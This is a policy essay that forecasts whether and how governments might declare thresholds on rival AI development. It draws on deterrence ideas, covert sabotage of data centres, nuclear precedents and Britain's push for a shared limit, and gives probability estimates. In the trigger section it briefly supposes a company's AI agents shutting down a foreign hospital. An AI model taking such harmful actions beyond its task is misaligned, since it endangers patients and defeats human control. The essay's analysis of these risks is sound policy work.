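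Israel lost some support over its raid on Osirak. Washington suspended the delivery of six fighter aircraft and voted for a Security Council resolution condemning the raid. The British government told parliament that the raid was "clearly contrary" to the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force (Hansard 1981). The response to Israel's 2007 attack in Syria was much friendlier. Yadlin gives Israel's silence as one reason, along with North Korea's part in the project and Syria's concealment of it from inspectors. Israel also told its main allies before the attack.

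Governments seem to have even more reason to stay silent about AI sabotage than about a bombing, though this is an inference. A bombed building is obvious, but a developer might blame a corrupted training run on bad software or faulty chips. By staying silent, the saboteur would gain time and spare the rival's leaders a public insult they would have to answer.

Yadlin also describes a timing problem that could discourage an announcement. A reactor is easiest to attack early on, when few others will think the attack legitimate. By the time they do, the reactor is running and an attack is no longer possible. An AI project could pose a similar problem. Early training runs look like ordinary business, and once engineers have copied a finished model to other sites, destroying one data centre achieves little. A government that learned of the project late might not want to use any of its remaining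 weeks for a public warning.

A rival cannot avoid crossing a line it does not know about. Bombing the Syrian reactor stopped that project, but an unacknowledged attack gives other governments only a rough idea of what the attacker will tolerate. A laboratory that mistakes sabotage for a chip fault learns nothing about those limits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters a state even if it can't tell who is responsible. That works only if the state believes that holding back would make it safer. If it expects sabotage whatever it does, it may as well protect its data centres and continue.

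Delaney has a better argument for vagueness. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets or drones, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. He adds that China could begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show Washington where the limit was and leave time to negotiate. Both points depend on the rival already suspecting that a limit exists. A private message can create that suspicion, and it spares the rival the embarrassment of giving in to a public ultimatum.

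Publishing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The Begin Doctrine was public after 1981, and Syria still secretly built a reactor. Yadlin warns that Israel's enemies learned from the raids, and that Iran's centrifuges are easier to disperse, hide and protect than a reactor. A public limit on large AI data centres could likewise push work into smaller, hidden ones.

A state that mainly wants to stop one project has good reason to say nothing in public. A state that wants to influence what others attempt has to communicate with them, but it can often do so in private. Public declarations make most sense when the audience includes allies, companies or voters, or when a private warning has already failed.

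### The leader in AI and the state behind it

The United States leads in AI, and a general limit on development would constrain OpenAI and Anthropic before it constrained anyone in China. That probably rules out an early American threat over a rival's recursive AI self-improvement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A government with this view would sooner warn China against using AI in attacks than against training a model.

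Washington might also threaten massive retaliation for sabotage, a strategy that Wildeford and Delaney describe. That would be deterrence, but it would not limit how far a rival could develop AI.

Some American politicians want restraint at home instead. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang about losing control of superintelligence. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, was one of the three people who proposed MAIM. A ban on superintelligence would be a strong restraint pledge because it would bind companies, but Donald Trump seems very unlikely to sign it.

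China has more to fear from a rival's success. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that Beijing would expect a near-total loss of power, which suggests a strong motive to make a threat. But he also says Beijing might hold back because it expects to catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen model weights, or because it fears fierce retaliation, especially if Washington has publicly promised it.

A public Chinese threat would have other drawbacks that Delaney does not discuss. It would signal to Chinese investors, engineers and citizens that their government expected to lose, and it would give American officials a strong argument for tighter chip controls. Beijing can avoid both by repeating its general principle against seeking "absolute military advantage" and keeping its options for sabotage secret.

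### Russia and the middle powers

Russia has less to lose by making a threat. It has no leading AI company that a limit would hold back, and others can't entirely ignore it because it has a nuclear arsenal. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

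These arguments are about what Russia might do, and it could well act quietly. Putin also has a diplomatic reason to avoid an AI ultimatum for now. The Korea Times reported that Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, considered him a winner from the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign minister said that the three powers would keep coordinating through their officials, which would let Moscow raise the subject privately. If relations soured, Putin could make a threat with little preparation, but other governments might discount it because he has made so many threats about Ukraine.

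Middle powers are exposed to superintelligence but have little control over it. Few could credibly threaten the United States or China, and many depend on one of them for protection or trade. A shared limit suits them better than a threat, because they would give up little and it could restrain both countries.

Britain has already started asking for a threshold. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called AI that could build itself without human control a "dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. It would commit governments to human control, public benefit, openness about risks and independent checks on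 developers.

Burnham's appeal is probably the closest any leader has come to a declaration about AI development, but it falls short even in the broad sense. He did not promise that Britain would stop its own developers at a particular point, or say what should happen to a country that ignored the limit. His evidence was also tentative. Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that AI "could" outpace human oversight, though this was highly uncertain (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Such evidence may justify negotiations, but it would be a poor basis for an ultimatum.

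Britain has two advantages over most middle powers. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British pledge would affect one of the world's leading laboratories. Britain's institute also has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute could help other governments recognise when a threshold has been crossed, at least in laboratories that let it test their models.

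Israel is unusual among middle powers because it has publicly threatened weaker enemies over weapons they were still developing. It could extend the Begin Doctrine to a hostile neighbour's AI, for example if it thought Iran was using AI to design biological weapons. There is no sign that it plans to, but such a threat would resemble its earlier ones.

These motives suggest that the first shared limit on AI development will probably begin with a middle power. The first threat is more likely to come from the United States, over AI-enabled attacks, or from Russia. No published study has tested either guess.

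### The odds that anyone declares by the end of 2028

Under a broad definition, the first declaration was either the British nuclear pledge of 2022 or the Lima readouts of 2024. It remains unclear whether a government will set a definite limit on AI development as part of its foreign policy, or threaten another state over its AI.

One crude way to estimate the chance comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If something has not happened in t months, and nothing else is known about its timing, the chance that it will happen in the next T months is

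T / (t + T)

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, appeared in March 2025, and no government had declared a threshold by December 2026, 21 months later. Another 25 months remain until the end of 2028. Dividing those 25 months by the full 46 gives a 54 per cent chance of a declaration in that time. Counting from the Woodside summit of November 2023 instead raises the elapsed time to 37 months and lowers the chance to 40 per cent. This year's incidents and Burnham's campaign are reasons to go higher, while Trump's dislike of international rules is a reason to go lower. About 50 per cent seems fair for a declaration of either kind by the end of 2028.

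### Fourteen precedents and their limits

If a government does declare a threshold, older declarations give some idea of the form it might take. The fourteen below are sorted by the form each is best known for.

| Form | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or remark | Kennedy 1962, Nixon 1969, Carter 1980, Obama 2012, Netanyahu 2012, Harris's anti-satellite moratorium 2022, Putin 2024 | 7 |
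| Government statement | China 1964, Israel 1981 | 2 |
| Law | China 2005, North Korea 2022 | 2 |
| Joint text or matching readouts | NATO 2014, Lima 2024 | 2 |
| Doctrine paper | United States 2011 | 1 |

Half of the fourteen cases are speeches or remarks, and ten are threats. The four that are not threats are the pledges of 1964, 1969 and 2022 and the Lima understanding.

The sample is hand-picked, so these proportions are weak evidence. People remember a president on television or a prime minister with a drawing of a bomb more readily than a paragraph deep in a strategy paper. Private warnings are missing unless somebody revealed them, and even revealed ones may not qualify. Biden's list, for example, is not among the fourteen because he kept its contents private.

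Small changes to the list also change the result. The list omits the American laws of 1985 and 1994 that penalised foreign nuclear programmes, although they resemble a limit on AI development more closely than several of the cases it includes. Adding them would reduce the share of speeches to 7 of 16, or 44 per cent, and double the number of laws. However, speeches by Kim Jong Un and Hillary Clinton preceded the North Korean law of 2022 and the American strategy of 2011. Counting those two cases as speeches would raise the share to 9 of the original 14, or 64 per cent.

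Only two of the ten threats, Israel's in 1981 and 2012, concerned a weapon that the other state was still developing. The rest were about attacks, invasions, secession or existing weapons. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China, Russia and the United States could. A public threat over a nuclear power's AI research would have no real parallel among the fourteen.

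### Setting the AI record against the precedents

Governments have mostly promised restraint in military AI, in conference papers, posture reviews, white papers and readouts that officials negotiated or drafted at length. None of these promises threatens another state over its AI. Bessent's television interview about Shenzhen is an exception in form, since the news came in a minister's remark.

Nobody appears to have counted all these statements, so their proportions have to be assumed. Suppose that leaders' speeches and remarks account for 10 per cent of them, joint texts 40, doctrine papers 25, other government statements 20 and laws 5. The estimate for each form is then

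w × (share of precedents) + (1 − w) × (share of the AI record)

where w is the weight on the older precedents. With equal weights, speeches come to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 per cent. The last three columns show how the answer changes with the weight, in rounded percentages.

| Form | Precedents | AI record (assumed) | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or remark | 50 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
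| Joint text or matching readouts | 14 | 40 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Government statement | 14 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| Doctrine paper | 7 | 25 | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Law | 14 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Speeches are narrowly the most likely form if the older precedents and the AI record get equal weight, but joint texts overtake them if the precedents get less than about 46 per cent. There is no neutral way to choose the weights. The precedents are a better guide to threats, because the AI record contains none, but the AI record is better for pledges and shared limits, because it shows what governments have been willing to publish about this technology and how.

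With a 50 per cent chance that any government declares a threshold by the end of 2028, equal weights give a 15 per cent chance that the first declaration is a leader's speech or remark and about a 14 per cent chance that it is a joint text. The other three forms together make up the remaining 21 percentage points or so.

The same method gives a 36 per cent chance that a declaration would be framed as a threat, because threats make up 71 per cent of the precedents and none of the AI record, and the two are weighted equally. Multiplying that by the 50 per cent chance of any declaration gives an 18 per cent chance of a threat by the end of 2028. If one threat in five concerns development, as among the precedents, the chance of a public threat over a rival's AI development is about 4 per cent. Adding the two American nuclear laws to the precedents would raise it to about 6 per cent. These figures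 are rough, and a single crisis could make them obsolete.

### How a trigger would change the answer

After a serious AI-enabled attack, the declaration would more likely be a leader's remark, because voters would want to hear from the leader that day. Its framing would depend on whether the government could name a culprit. When an attack in late November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, and he responded with an inquiry, a review of cyber defences and his call for shared guardrails. If they had traced the attack to a foreign government, he would have been under pressure to threaten retaliation.

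An accident would probably have a different effect. If a company's AI agents shut down a foreign hospital, the two governments would have a common problem and could discuss it through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. They might then agree in writing on when each must shut down a dangerous system. An accident that killed many people could also lead a government to restrict its own laboratories without waiting for anyone else.

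A government that learned of a breakthrough through secret intelligence would probably give a private warning first, to protect its source or, if the evidence was doubtful, to avoid a public mistake. Begin's messages to Washington suggest that a worried state would probably first ask the project's friends and suppliers to stop helping it. For AI, those would be chipmakers, cloud companies and the governments that regulate them. If that failed, the state might sabotage the project and decide afterwards whether to explain itself, as Israel did in 1981 but chose not to do in 2007. A leak could force an earlier public statement, probably in a speech by the state's leader.

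A scheduled summit makes a joint text more likely, because officials need something for their leaders to sign. The G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before then. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could block a definite limit. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A sentence endorsing "human control" looks achievable there, but a ban on recursive self-improvement would require Trump to change his mind. Burnham has said the world cannot wait until the summit to act.

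A summit can also delay a threat. Leaders rarely issue an ultimatum to a government they hope to host in a few weeks, so a threat is more likely in the months after a failed summit than in the months before it.

### Signs to look for

Some preparations would be visible in advance, though none would be conclusive.

| Outcome | What might come before it |
|---|---|
| Threat in a speech | A government blames a named state for an AI-enabled attack, and several ministers begin using the same new warning |
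| Threshold in doctrine | Washington adopts a narrower definition of super intelligence, or the American reviews due in early 2027 recommend thresholds |
| Law | Congress makes chip bans or sanctions depend on what China develops |
| Restraint pledge | A government orders its own laboratories to stop at a stated point |
| Shared limit | Negotiators define a forbidden kind of AI research, or two governments print the same sentence about it |
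| Private warning or silent action | Intelligence chiefs make unexplained visits to allies, or a country's data centres suffer repeated unexplained failures |

The signs in the last row are the easiest to miss. In the autumn of 1980, Lewis reported "thinly veiled straws" in the wind about an Israeli attack on Osirak. Two days after the raid, he sent the secretary of state a list of three earlier occasions when Israel had signalled its intentions, citing by number the cables in which he had reported them.
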